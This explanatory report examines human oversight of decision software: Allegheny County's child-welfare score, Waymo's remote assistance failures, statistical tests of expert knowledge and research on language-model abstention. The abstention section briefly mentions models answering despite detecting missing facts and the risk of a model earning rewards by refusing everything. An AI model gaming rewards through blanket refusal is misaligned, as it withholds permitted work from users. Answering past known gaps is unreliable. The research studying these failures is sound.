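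The county replaced the first version in December 2018 and still describes the tool as in use. On its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county describes the score as the estimated likelihood that a child will be harmed within two years. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) defines it more narrowly in a report, as the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal. Harm and removal aren't the same, as one screener pointed out to Kawakami and colleagues. Only the agency can have children removed, so its own involvement makes removal more likely.

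Critics also object to the records behind the score. The American Civil Liberties Union found higher scores for households with disabled residents, according to *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI incidents. *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an article from a group that campaigns against such tools, reports that a federal inquiry into disability discrimination has been open since 2022 without public findings, and that the federal government is offering child-welfare agencies up to ten grants of $400,000 to $600,000 each to try predictive software.

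The staff have also changed. Many of those who faced the faulty scores had learned to judge a family before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether newer staff would do as well. Four of the nine screeners Kawakami and colleagues interviewed had never done the job without the tool. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that less experienced screeners' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked without it. Closer agreement may be an improvement while the scores are right, but if the queries started returning zeros again, the county might have fewer people who would investigate despite the scores.

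## Driverless cars that ask remote staff for help

Screeners in Allegheny County looked into every family themselves, with help from the software's score. Driverless cars reverse this arrangement, with the software driving and a person getting involved only when it asks for help. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, calls this remote assistance. It partly answers McCarthy's complaint that programs don't recognise their own limitations, because the car can stop and ask, much as a language model can ask for missing information. But the car then depends on someone being available and giving the right answer.

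### What the car asks

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car reaching a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern. The car may ask a remote assistant to confirm which lane the cones close. The assistant sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind to see what happened just before. The assistant can answer the question, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path.

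According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), a car asks for help when a situation is ambiguous and more context might be useful, even if it could confidently continue alone. Nobody watches the car until it asks. The request goes to an available assistant with the right training, who usually handles it in seconds and then returns to a common pool. The software stays in control of the car while it waits, and in most cases resolves the question before anyone answers. The software can also reject the advice. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to enter it.

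In remote driving, a person steers and brakes the car from a distance. This requires an almost immediate picture of the road, whereas advice about traffic cones is still useful a moment later. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. Its closest equivalent is a tool that prompts a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, which by February 2026 it had used only in training. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on replies from seven companies.

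Remote assistants can do useful work within these limits. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. But if a car won't move, somebody has to go to it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer getting into a Waymo car and driving it out of the way.

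### A wrong answer about a school bus

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a bus picking up pupils, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

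Nobody was hurt. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, gives no cause for the remote assistant's wrong answer. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant replied. The moving traffic may have made it look as though the signals were off, but that is a guess.

The software was doing the right thing until the remote assistant answered. It then seems to have given the person's answer more weight than it deserved, which is the reverse of automation bias, where people rely too much on software.

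Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Those assurances are more convincing for advice about which path to take than for advice about how to interpret a scene. A car can check a suggested path against its sensors, which will detect a cyclist in the way. But if it asks about a bus because it can't interpret its sensor data, it has much less to check the answer against.

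Two questions in the same report are whether the assistant had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and need only a local licence, but this one was in Michigan. An outdated picture is also an unlikely explanation, because the car had already stopped for the bus when it requested help, and the bus's arms were still out when the car left.

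One wrong answer can't show how often remote assistants make mistakes. Austin's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. These figures don't show in how many of these cases the car had asked for help. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 to update their software. Most of the violations came after the update, and the federal road-safety regulator is now examining whether it was adequate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

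### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. But a car might first ask a remote assistant to confirm that it should go, and wait at the junction for the answer. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo describes this check as a precaution that dates from its early deployment and had worked well in smaller outages.

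Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services, that traffic signals began to fail at about noon during a San Francisco power outage and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests to remote staff rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited for a reply at junctions where the signals were dark, which added to the traffic jams. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its taxi service and sped up its efforts to park its cars or call them back to the depot. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

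Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 cars that spent time in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to move the car in the rest, at least 63 according to the county's transportation authority, the SFCTA. Waymo points out that the total includes cars caught in traffic as well as those stopped at dark signals, so it overstates the number of cars that were waiting for confirmation.

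*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes stopped Waymo cars blocking emergency responders. One blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a crew on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline and spent most of the time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The SFCTA reports that Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests. So the surge also delayed dispatchers in telling Waymo which cars most urgently needed attention.

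A backlog of requests can't explain every blockage, because firefighters found a Waymo car in their way at 2:20 pm, more than two and a half hours before the surge Waymo describes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, which may have left some cars unable to reach remote staff. Waymo doesn't mention this in its explanation to the commission.

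Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That fits Waymo's account, in which the cars sent requests for help and waited for replies, as designed. Waymo had kept a rule that depended on quick replies without making sure enough staff were available to give them.

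### Why the requests came together

Sharing assistants among many cars works well on an ordinary day because most requests are unrelated. For example, strange cones in Phoenix don't make a car in San Francisco ask for help. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, according to *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars for each assistant, although not every car is on the road at once. Waymo decides how many assistants it needs based on expected mileage and past requests by city and time of day. Past requests are a poor guide to a large power cut, when hundreds of cars send the same request within an hour or two.

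An invented example shows how quickly requests for help can exceed what the remote staff can handle. A company has 600 cars on the road and ten assistants. Each request takes one minute, so the assistants can answer ten a minute. On an ordinary evening, each car asks for help once every two hours. In a blackout, it asks after every 20 minutes of driving.

| | Ordinary evening | Blackout | Blackout, twice the staff | Blackout, cars told about it |
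|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving time between requests | 120 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Requests per minute with all cars moving | 5 | 30 | 30 | 7 |
| Requests the staff can answer per minute | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Cars waiting once the queue settles | about 5 | 400 | 200 | about 7 |
| Time until a car gets its answer | 1 minute | 40 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 minute |

In the second column, requests arrive three times as fast as the staff can answer them. The queue grows until 400 cars are waiting and the 200 still moving produce only ten requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer. Half the assistants are idle at any moment on an ordinary evening, but the company would need three times as many assistants to keep the whole fleet moving in the blackout.

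The example assumes that cars never resolve their own questions, which overstates the length of the queue. It also assumes that requests take no more time than usual during a blackout, which probably understates the queue's length.

Nobody outside Waymo can do this calculation with real figures. In the letter to Markey, the company declined to disclose how many requests its cars make per mile or how many cars each assistant serves, and all seven companies refused to tell the senator how often remote staff step in. Waymo says the average request gets a reply in "a matter of seconds", but the average could stay that low even if hundreds of cars waited half an hour on one evening. Dividing the 829 cars in San Francisco by the 70 assistants wouldn't show how many cars each assistant serves, because the assistants also serve other cities and may answer only the kinds of request they have trained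 for.

### Telling all the cars at once

The assistants were giving hundreds of cars much the same context, one car at a time. Waymo already knew about the blackout and had begun returning cars to the depot at about 3 pm because its own buildings had lost power. The context was missing because the software didn't have this information in a usable form.

Waymo has since added a way to mark a region as having a power outage, so that cars there can attribute dark signals to the outage and ask for help less often. This change corresponds to the last column of the example, where it helps more than doubling the staff. The mark doesn't show whether a police officer is directing traffic at a particular corner, as officers did that evening, so the car still has to recognise that itself or ask.

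Waymo now also gets an automatic alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. On the day of the power cut, almost an hour passed between the rise in requests and the decision to suspend the service. Both changes are sensible, but as Waymo describes them, they deal with dark traffic lights, and after an earthquake the requests might all be about rubble in the road.

Other companies describe more general safeguards. Zoox, which also runs driverless taxis, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer taxis available when necessary. That would limit the queue of requests, whatever they were about. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, says that a truck whose request goes unanswered will carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. A car at a jammed city junction may have nowhere to pull over. Neither company has published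 evidence of how its safeguard performs in a citywide emergency.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood called for Waymo to be able to expand its workforce quickly in an emergency, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Waymo would not say when it would increase its capacity. Calling in extra staff at short notice works only if they have already trained for the kind of request that is piling up, so the company would have to train and pay assistants it needs only a few days a year.

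## How errors of context are found

The wrong answer about the school bus was discovered because the car visibly broke a traffic law and investigators could find the question it had sent. An unsuitable prescription rarely attracts such attention, so researchers have had to look for contextual errors in other ways. The cases so far used five methods, each of which finds some errors and misses others.

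| Method and example | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review of real advice, as when a clinician graded the medication reviews | Advice that conflicts with the record or with how care works | Any circumstance missing from the record that the expert reads |
| Constructed tests with a hidden condition, such as the car wash question | Whether software applies a particular piece of common sense | Conditions nobody thought to test, and how often the problem arises in ordinary use |
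| Experiments that add or withhold information, such as the patient's history in the X-ray study | How much that information changes decisions on average | The effect of information the researchers didn't have |
| Comparing overrides with outcomes, as in the bail study | Whether operators' disagreements with the software improve results | Which fact an operator used, and what would have followed the opposite decision |
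| Incident reports, such as the account of the school bus | Failures that nobody anticipated | Failures that look like bad luck, and how common any failure is |

Constructed tests and experiments depend on somebody already suspecting what the software might miss. Incident reports can reveal errors nobody suspected, but only if somebody notices the damage and connects it with the software. If Mrs Hart ends up in hospital with very high blood sugar, the staff will probably record a complication of diabetes, and nobody will report the program that recommended a second injection.

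An error found by one method can suggest a test for another. If the hospital did trace Mrs Hart's case back to the software, it could test the program on fifty similar records, half of them with a note that the patient's carer had left. That would show whether the program uses such notes, but not whether it takes account of other circumstances, such as a patient's broken fridge.

### Why high accuracy can hide the problem

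Suppose 1,000 patients have the same test results as Mrs Hart, and a second injection is right for 950 of them. Software that recommends it to everyone is 95% accurate. Another program recognises the 50 exceptions but gets the dose slightly wrong for 60 other patients, so it is 94% accurate. A hospital that compares only these two figures will buy the first program, even though it makes the wrong recommendation for all 50 patients whose circumstances should change the treatment.

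Accuracy scores can also make software look worse than it is when test questions leave out necessary context. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) examines standard tests of factual knowledge, in which some questions have no single answer without further context. The question in its title, for example, doesn't specify the country or the year. When the researchers added the missing details to such questions, the models' scores consistently rose.

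### A test of whether experts know more than the software

Imagine another patient, Mrs Lane, whose record is identical to Mrs Hart's but whose daughter still gives her the injection every morning. The software has to give both women the same advice. If a doctor treats them differently and both decisions turn out well, the doctor may have known about the daughters or may have been lucky. A single pair of patients can't settle this, but many pairs can. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, built a statistical test on this idea:

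1. Find pairs of past cases that look the same to the software, or as nearly the same as possible.
2. Count the errors that the experts made in these cases.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the two decisions, so that each case gets the decision the expert made about the other. Then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and calculate the share of repetitions with fewer errors than the experts really made. A coin toss decides whether to include a tie.

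This share, which Alur and colleagues call τ, serves as a p-value. The hypothesis under test is

*Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*

where *X* is the information the software has, *Ŷ* is the expert's decision and *Y* is what happened. The formula means that, for anyone who already knows *X*, the expert's decision provides no further information about the outcome. If that is true, the expert could just as easily have made the two decisions in a pair the other way round, so swapping them should remove errors about as often as it adds them. If swapping nearly always adds errors, the expert was probably using something outside *X*.

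In a small invented example, doctors have decided whether to admit 20 patients, who form ten identical pairs. In four pairs, swapping can't change the number of errors, because the doctor made the same decision about both patients or both had the same outcome. In each of the other six, only one patient needed to be in hospital and the doctor admitted only one. The doctor chose the right patient in five of these pairs and the wrong one in the sixth. Six coin tosses can fall in 64 equally likely ways:

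| Pairs with the right patient admitted after swapping | Ways this can happen | Errors compared with the doctor's real decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | Two fewer |
| 5 | 6 | The same |
| 4 or fewer | 57 | More |

With half of the ties counted, τ is (1 + 3) / 64, or about 6%, which is suggestive but above the usual 5% threshold. If the doctor had been right in all six pairs, τ would be below 1%. The rule for ties makes the test somewhat lenient in small samples, since the chance of getting at least five pairs right by luck is 7 in 64, or 11%. The difference hardly matters when there are many informative pairs.

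The test can detect extra knowledge even in an expert who is less accurate than the software. Alur and colleagues simulated outcomes that depended on two facts. The algorithm had only one of them but used it perfectly, while the expert had both but used them crudely. The expert's mean squared error was twice the algorithm's (2.67 vs. 1.33), yet the test detected the expert's extra knowledge in 94% of the simulated datasets.

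### Emergency doctors and bleeding patients

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three American hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. A doctor had to decide whether to admit each patient or send them home. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, uses nine facts, such as blood pressure, pulse and whether the patient has fainted. According to guidelines, doctors can safely send home patients who score 0 or 1. A doctor can also ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely, but the score doesn't include this.

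The researchers counted an admission as right if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as right if the patient neither died nor came back bleeding in that time. By this standard, the doctors were right about 55% of patients. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% of all patients had a bad outcome. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60% of patients, but it would have sent home about 2% of those with a bad outcome, compared with 1% for the doctors.

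The doctors' judgement helped to distinguish between patients with identical inputs to the score, although a hospital might conclude from these figures that it doesn't need that judgement. Among 1,000 pairs of such patients, a swap would have changed the number of errors in 44. The doctors had chosen correctly in 42 of them and wrongly in two (τ < 0.001). With only 100 pairs, the counts were five and one, as in the invented example, and τ was 0.061.

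The doctors evidently had useful information that the score lacked, but the test doesn't show what it was. It may have come from a conversation with the patient or from elsewhere in the medical record, where a better score could use it. The score also converts blood results into broad bands, so two "identical" patients could have different haemoglobin levels. When Alur and colleagues matched patients on the exact values instead, no two patients were exactly alike, but the doctors still chose correctly in 36 of 42 informative pairs.

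Inexact matches can make the test detect knowledge that the expert doesn't have. In another simulation, the expert knew nothing beyond the software's inputs, but the researchers paired all 500 cases, however different they were. The test then wrongly detected extra knowledge every time. Small samples can make the test miss real knowledge. With 200 cases, it reliably detected only experts who chose correctly in about 75% of pairs, while with 1,200 cases it could detect those who did so in about 60%.

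The hospital data may also be biased, because the decision to admit or discharge a patient can affect the recorded outcome. An admitted patient is more likely to get urgent treatment, which makes the admission count as correct. A patient who is sent home and later goes to a hospital outside the network counts as a correct discharge. Both effects would make the doctors look better informed than they were. The specialists who decided on urgent treatment were usually not the doctors who had admitted the patient, which reduces the bias but can't remove it.

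### From extra knowledge to better decisions

Even if the doctors know something useful, a hospital still has to work out when to ask them. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) studied the same patients again in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*. Matching on all nine inputs split the 2,893 patients in their main sample into 669 groups, most of them too small to analyse. The researchers therefore sorted patients into seven larger groups, within which a simple decision tree could find no further useful distinctions. The doctors' decisions still helped to predict outcomes within these groups, but adding them to the predictions only lowered the mean squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not a significant improvement.

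The doctors' knowledge was more valuable in some groups than in others, so the researchers also considered consulting doctors only for some patients. Under one policy, doctors would decide for a single group and a fixed rule would decide for the other 86% of patients. The hospital would then admit 54% of the patients who didn't need it, down from 77% when doctors decided for everyone. But it would admit only 97.4% of those who did need it, down from 99.7% and below the guideline minimum of 99%.

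*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) uses the same approach to find a difference hidden by averages. Eight algorithms and three radiologists checked 500 chest X-rays for collapsed lung tissue, and overall they did about equally well. But for 148 of the patients, all eight algorithms reported a collapse. The three radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the patients in this group who didn't have one.

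Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed every algorithm on these patients, but this depends on the measure. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapse and 42 did not. Each algorithm therefore made 42 errors, all false alarms. The radiologists made 41, 51 and 41 errors, because they also missed real cases. They could distinguish between patients whom the algorithms treated alike, but hardly reduced the number of mistakes. They saw only the X-ray, so whatever they added came from skill in reading the image rather than knowledge of the patient's circumstances.

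The test becomes harder to interpret when experts choose an action instead of making a prediction. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, applied it to college advisers at Georgia State University. If an adviser sends a student to a careers counsellor and the student's grades improve, the adviser may have known that this student needed counselling, or counselling may help anyone. Schechtman and colleagues show that records of past decisions can't separate these explanations, so passing the test is necessary but not sufficient to show expertise.

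The advisers had logged 5,269 meetings and chosen their actions from a list of 20. Five kinds of action passed at the 5% level, at which one test in 20 passes by luck alone. The advisers' notes, the only indication of what they knew, provide some independent support because they describe money troubles and personal circumstances missing from the college's data.

### Whether software can notice what it lacks

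All these methods rely on people to find the errors afterwards. It would be better if the software could warn the operator at the time.

Many programs attach a confidence score to an answer, such as a 95% probability that it is right. In the example of the 1,000 patients, a score of 95% would be accurate on average, but the program would also give it to all 50 wrong recommendations. A low score can help a doctor notice a patient whose recorded data are unusual or ambiguous. Mrs Hart's data are neither, so she would get the same score as Mrs Lane.

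Software can also abstain, which means declining to answer because it lacks enough information. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test for language models, counts a request for clarification as abstaining too. A single answer with no caveat doesn't count.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, gave language models questions that lacked a necessary fact. The models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of them, although they answered most of the complete questions correctly. The researchers then trained two models with rewards for abstaining when they should, and had another model check their written reasoning for signs that they had noticed the gap:

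| Model | Abstained before training | Abstained after training | Noticed the gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 21.1% | 63.6% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 18.6% | 52.7% | 64.7% |

Even after training, each model answered at least 12% of the questions despite having detected that something was missing. The models that mentioned the hole in the funnel did the same when they scheduled the trips.

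Gu and colleagues reduced this problem by training models to classify a question as answerable or not before trying to solve it, and to stop if they classified it as unanswerable. The training also penalised abstaining on complete questions, since otherwise a model could have earned rewards by refusing everything. The models then abstained almost every time they detected a gap, but this can't help with gaps they don't detect. Gu and colleagues think that long reasoning gives a model more chances to build on unsupported assumptions. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a result that fits this explanation.

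Software helps an operator more by asking a question than by abstaining, but asking is harder because the software has to work out what to ask. *QuestBench* (2025) found that most language models had difficulty telling which problems lacked information. Their ability to do so was only weakly correlated with their ability to name the missing fact, so a model may recognise that it needs more information and still ask for the wrong thing. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions.

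These experiments probably make the task easier than it is in practice. Gu and colleagues define a question as answerable if the information provided determines exactly one valid answer. A mathematics problem with a missing number fails that standard, but so would almost every decision about a patient. A program that abstained whenever a relevant fact might be missing would abstain for every patient, because nobody can list all the facts that might matter. It has to select which missing facts to ask about. A hospital could program it to ask who gives the injections whenever an elderly patient takes insulin, but then a person would have supplied the common sense in advance.

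### Circumstances nobody recorded

Analysts can see a blank in a record, but El Mir, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Moving beyond the empty cell* that they usually lack the context in which staff collected the data, or failed to. In intensive care, for example, a nurse may skip an overnight blood-sugar check because the patient doesn't speak English and waking them would also mean finding an interpreter. The paper cites an analysis of almost 25,000 patients in which English speakers had about 8% more of these checks than other patients.

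Analysts often fill blanks with estimates, for instance from similar patients, a method called imputation. An estimate may be close to the true value, but it hides that nobody checked. A program that uses frequent checks as a sign of serious illness might also underestimate how ill patients who speak no English are, if staff check them less often.

El Mir and colleagues also describe "invisible" missing data, which leave no blank in the record because the patient never reaches the point where staff would enter anything. Indigenous Australians are almost four times as likely as other patients to leave intensive care against medical advice. People who leave this way have a death rate about 46% higher over the next eight years (95% confidence interval 1% to 110%). The hospital has no further measurements for them, so a model trained on its data will underestimate how ill they are.

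The paper goes further and claims that health data are essentially never missing at random. Its examples make this plausible in many settings, but it is a review and doesn't measure how often the claim is true. Statisticians already have a category for data whose absence depends on the missing values themselves, but they need outside knowledge to recognise when it applies. This supports El Mir and colleagues' proposal to involve nurses, social workers and patients from the start. These people could explain why the overnight checks are missing for a whole group, though they are less likely to know that one patient's daughter has moved away.

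Such an error is hardest to find when nobody can see what the other decision would have led to. Suppose a man with a high risk score has just moved in with a brother who would drive him to court, but nobody mentions this and the judge detains him. An expert who reviews the report will agree with the decision. Alur and colleagues' test can't use the case, because there is no outcome to compare with the decision. Nobody will file an incident report, since nothing visibly went wrong. Comparing strict and lenient judges, as the bail study did, can help estimate how many such people would have come to court, but it can't identify him.

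To find these errors, people have to look beyond the records, even in cases where nothing seems wrong. A hospital could have a nurse telephone a random sample of patients and ask how they manage their treatment. If a hidden circumstance made the advice useless for 2% of patients, a nurse who made 100 calls would find two of them on average, and would find none about 13% of the time. In the case of the man in jail, a telephone call could reveal the brother, but not whether the man would have come to court. To learn that, the court would have to release a random sample of the people it would otherwise detain, and accept responsibility for any crimes they committed.

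## Whether operators can be relied on to supply context: the competing views

A nurse can uncover hidden circumstances by phoning a sample of patients, but no hospital can call every patient before every decision. Most of the time, the only safeguard is the person who reads the recommendation. Researchers have argued about the value of this safeguard since the 1950s. Some think software will always need a person to notice when it has the situation wrong, while others think the person usually makes the decision worse. A third group thinks the person's value depends on the job the employer has given them. A fourth would rather change the software so that less depends on the operator.

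### Machines that take the world literally

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), warned in 1950 that automatic machines follow instructions literally. They act on their own model of the world and can't detect when it no longer fits. Wiener compared such a machine to the magic paw in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", which grants a couple's wish for £200 literally, by having them receive it as compensation for their son's death at work.

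David Woods and Erik Hollnagel, who study how people and machines work together, built on this warning. A literal-minded program can act correctly for the situation in its model when the real situation is different. A second injection might be right for Mrs Lane but wrong for Mrs Hart, even though their records are the same. Checking the program's reasoning won't reveal the mistake, because the reasoning is sound. Somebody has to compare the model with the world, using information that doesn't come from the software's inputs.

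In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, a program called MCAS acted on false sensor readings. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down whenever a sensor showed it pointing too high. It relied on a single sensor, which failed on both flights, so it kept pushing down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. MCAS controlled the aircraft directly, so it wasn't decision-support software, but a program that only makes recommendations can also rely on a single faulty sensor.

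The crashes are also a good argument against relying on operators. Trained pilots were flying both aircraft and could not save them. Software needs an outside check, but the person on the spot may not be able to provide one.

Woods replies that Boeing's design left those pilots little chance. Before the first crash, the manuals and training did not mention MCAS by name, so the crew didn't know there was a program to switch off. The second crew had a procedure for turning it off and moving the controls by hand, but by then the aircraft was diving too fast for them to turn the wheel. Woods calls such automation strong, silent and difficult to direct. He argues that designers should judge the person and the machine as one system, and make it easy to see the software's assumptions and change what it does. For Mrs Hart, the screen might show the assumption that she already gets one injection a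 day. A doctor who knew about the daughter would immediately see that this was false.

This view is convincing about the 737 MAX, but if every operator mistake counts as a design fault, no result could show that operators are unreliable. The view is testable only when somebody names a design change and predicts that operators will then catch more errors. Layton and colleagues named two such changes after the flight-planning experiment but did not test them.

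### Meehl's broken leg

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who also treated patients, had a much lower opinion of expert judgement. In a 1954 book, he compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas in about 20 studies, and the formulas nearly always did at least as well. The evidence grew over the next four decades but changed little. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, in which he wrote that no more than 5% of 136 studies favoured clinicians. In many of the others, however, the clinicians did about as well as the formula.

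In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that even "improper" formulas, whose weights nobody has fitted to the data, tend to beat experts. Such a formula can give every fact the same weight, as long as each counts in the right direction. Dawes thought people are good at knowing which facts to look for but bad at combining them. A formula combines them the same way every time, whereas an expert may weigh a missed appointment heavily on Monday and hardly at all on Friday.

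Meehl acknowledged that people should sometimes overrule a formula, and he gave the best-known example. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then you hear that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the formula, because the broken leg will keep him from going and such injuries are too rare for the formula to include.

Meehl also thought that psychologists claimed to have found broken legs far too often. A broken leg is special because anyone can confirm it with near certainty, and nobody needs a theory of the professor's personality to see what follows from it. A clinician who overrides a formula because of a patient's tone of voice has neither advantage. In 1989, Meehl, Dawes and David Faust argued that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, and so spoil more predictions than they improve.

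An invented example shows how this can happen even to a very observant operator. A program makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and gets 900 right. Twenty of the 100 errors are due to a "broken leg", a decisive fact about the case that the program didn't have.

| What the operator overrides | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| The 20 broken legs | 20 | 0 | 920 |
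| The 20 broken legs and 60 other cases that feel unusual | 25 | 55 | 870 |

The operator in the last row noticed every broken leg and still did worse than the program alone. If both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding helps only when the software is wrong in more than half of the cases the operator overrides. By Meehl's standard, the departure of Mrs Hart's daughter is a broken leg because it is easy to confirm and makes the second injection pointless, but the out-of-state address that misled the weaker bail judges does not qualify.

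Gordon Allport, another psychologist, objected that you can't infer anything about one person from a percentage. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent may still be certain to reoffend, or certain not to, because of something in his own life. Meehl answered that somebody has to decide anyway, and that following the odds leads to fewer mistakes over many cases. Allport's objection matters only if the expert can identify what is different about the person and judge its effect correctly.

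A harder objection is that an average over all cases can hide the few in which a person knows more than the formula. Meehl and William Grove attributed clinicians' better results in a handful of studies partly to chance and partly to the clinicians' having more data than the formula. An operator who knows the context is in the same position. But more information did not reliably help, and in the same body of research clinicians did relatively worse when the data included a clinical interview. Meehl's followers can therefore accept that operators sometimes know something useful and still want overrides to be rare and their outcomes tracked.

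### Jobs that people can't do

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, thought that much depended on which tasks the machine left to people. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automated a process because they considered operators unreliable, but left those same operators the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The operators had to watch the machine and take over when it failed.

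Bainbridge argued that people are bad at both monitoring an automated system and taking over from it. Even a motivated person can't watch closely for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Skills fade without use, so the operator who takes over is out of practice when the most skill is needed. That operator also has to work out the plant's present state, which someone who had been running it all morning would already know. She concluded that the best automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on training. A doctor who has approved a thousand good recommendations might similarly lose the habit of asking who gives the injections.

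In 2022, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. He argued that such policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe enough to adopt. He proposed that agencies first show that an algorithm suits the decision and that their form of oversight works, and submit this evidence for public review. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that supports his pessimism, in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

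The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest operator is blamed for an accident despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology. The remote assistant in Michigan could easily be blamed in this way for giving the wrong answer about the school bus, even though Waymo had designed a car that could stop correctly for the bus and then drive past it because of that one-word answer.

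Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County are the best counterexample to Green's view. They had little time and needed a supervisor's approval for some overrides, yet they often compensated for wrong scores, so the claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong. Green could reply that the county learned this only because an accidental fault produced wrong scores. Without that evidence, an agency that relied on its staff to compensate for errors would have been guessing that they could.

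Waiting for proof can also do harm. If people make better decisions with the software than without it, an agency that delays may leave families or patients with worse ones. Green's proposal is strongest where the software makes it easier to do something drastic, such as detain people, and weaker where it only flags a possible drug interaction.

### What the European Union requires of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the kind of policy that Green criticises. It requires developers of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it safely. For some remote biometric identification systems, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with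 possible exceptions for police and border control.

Most of this concerns what the overseer can learn about the software, and little concerns what the overseer knows about the case. A doctor could understand a program's limits perfectly and never find out that Mrs Hart's daughter has moved. *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly criticises the law for concentrating on developers and not dealing adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. Article 26 of the Act does require the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But it doesn't set a minimum time per decision, and it is unclear whether six minutes would count as support.

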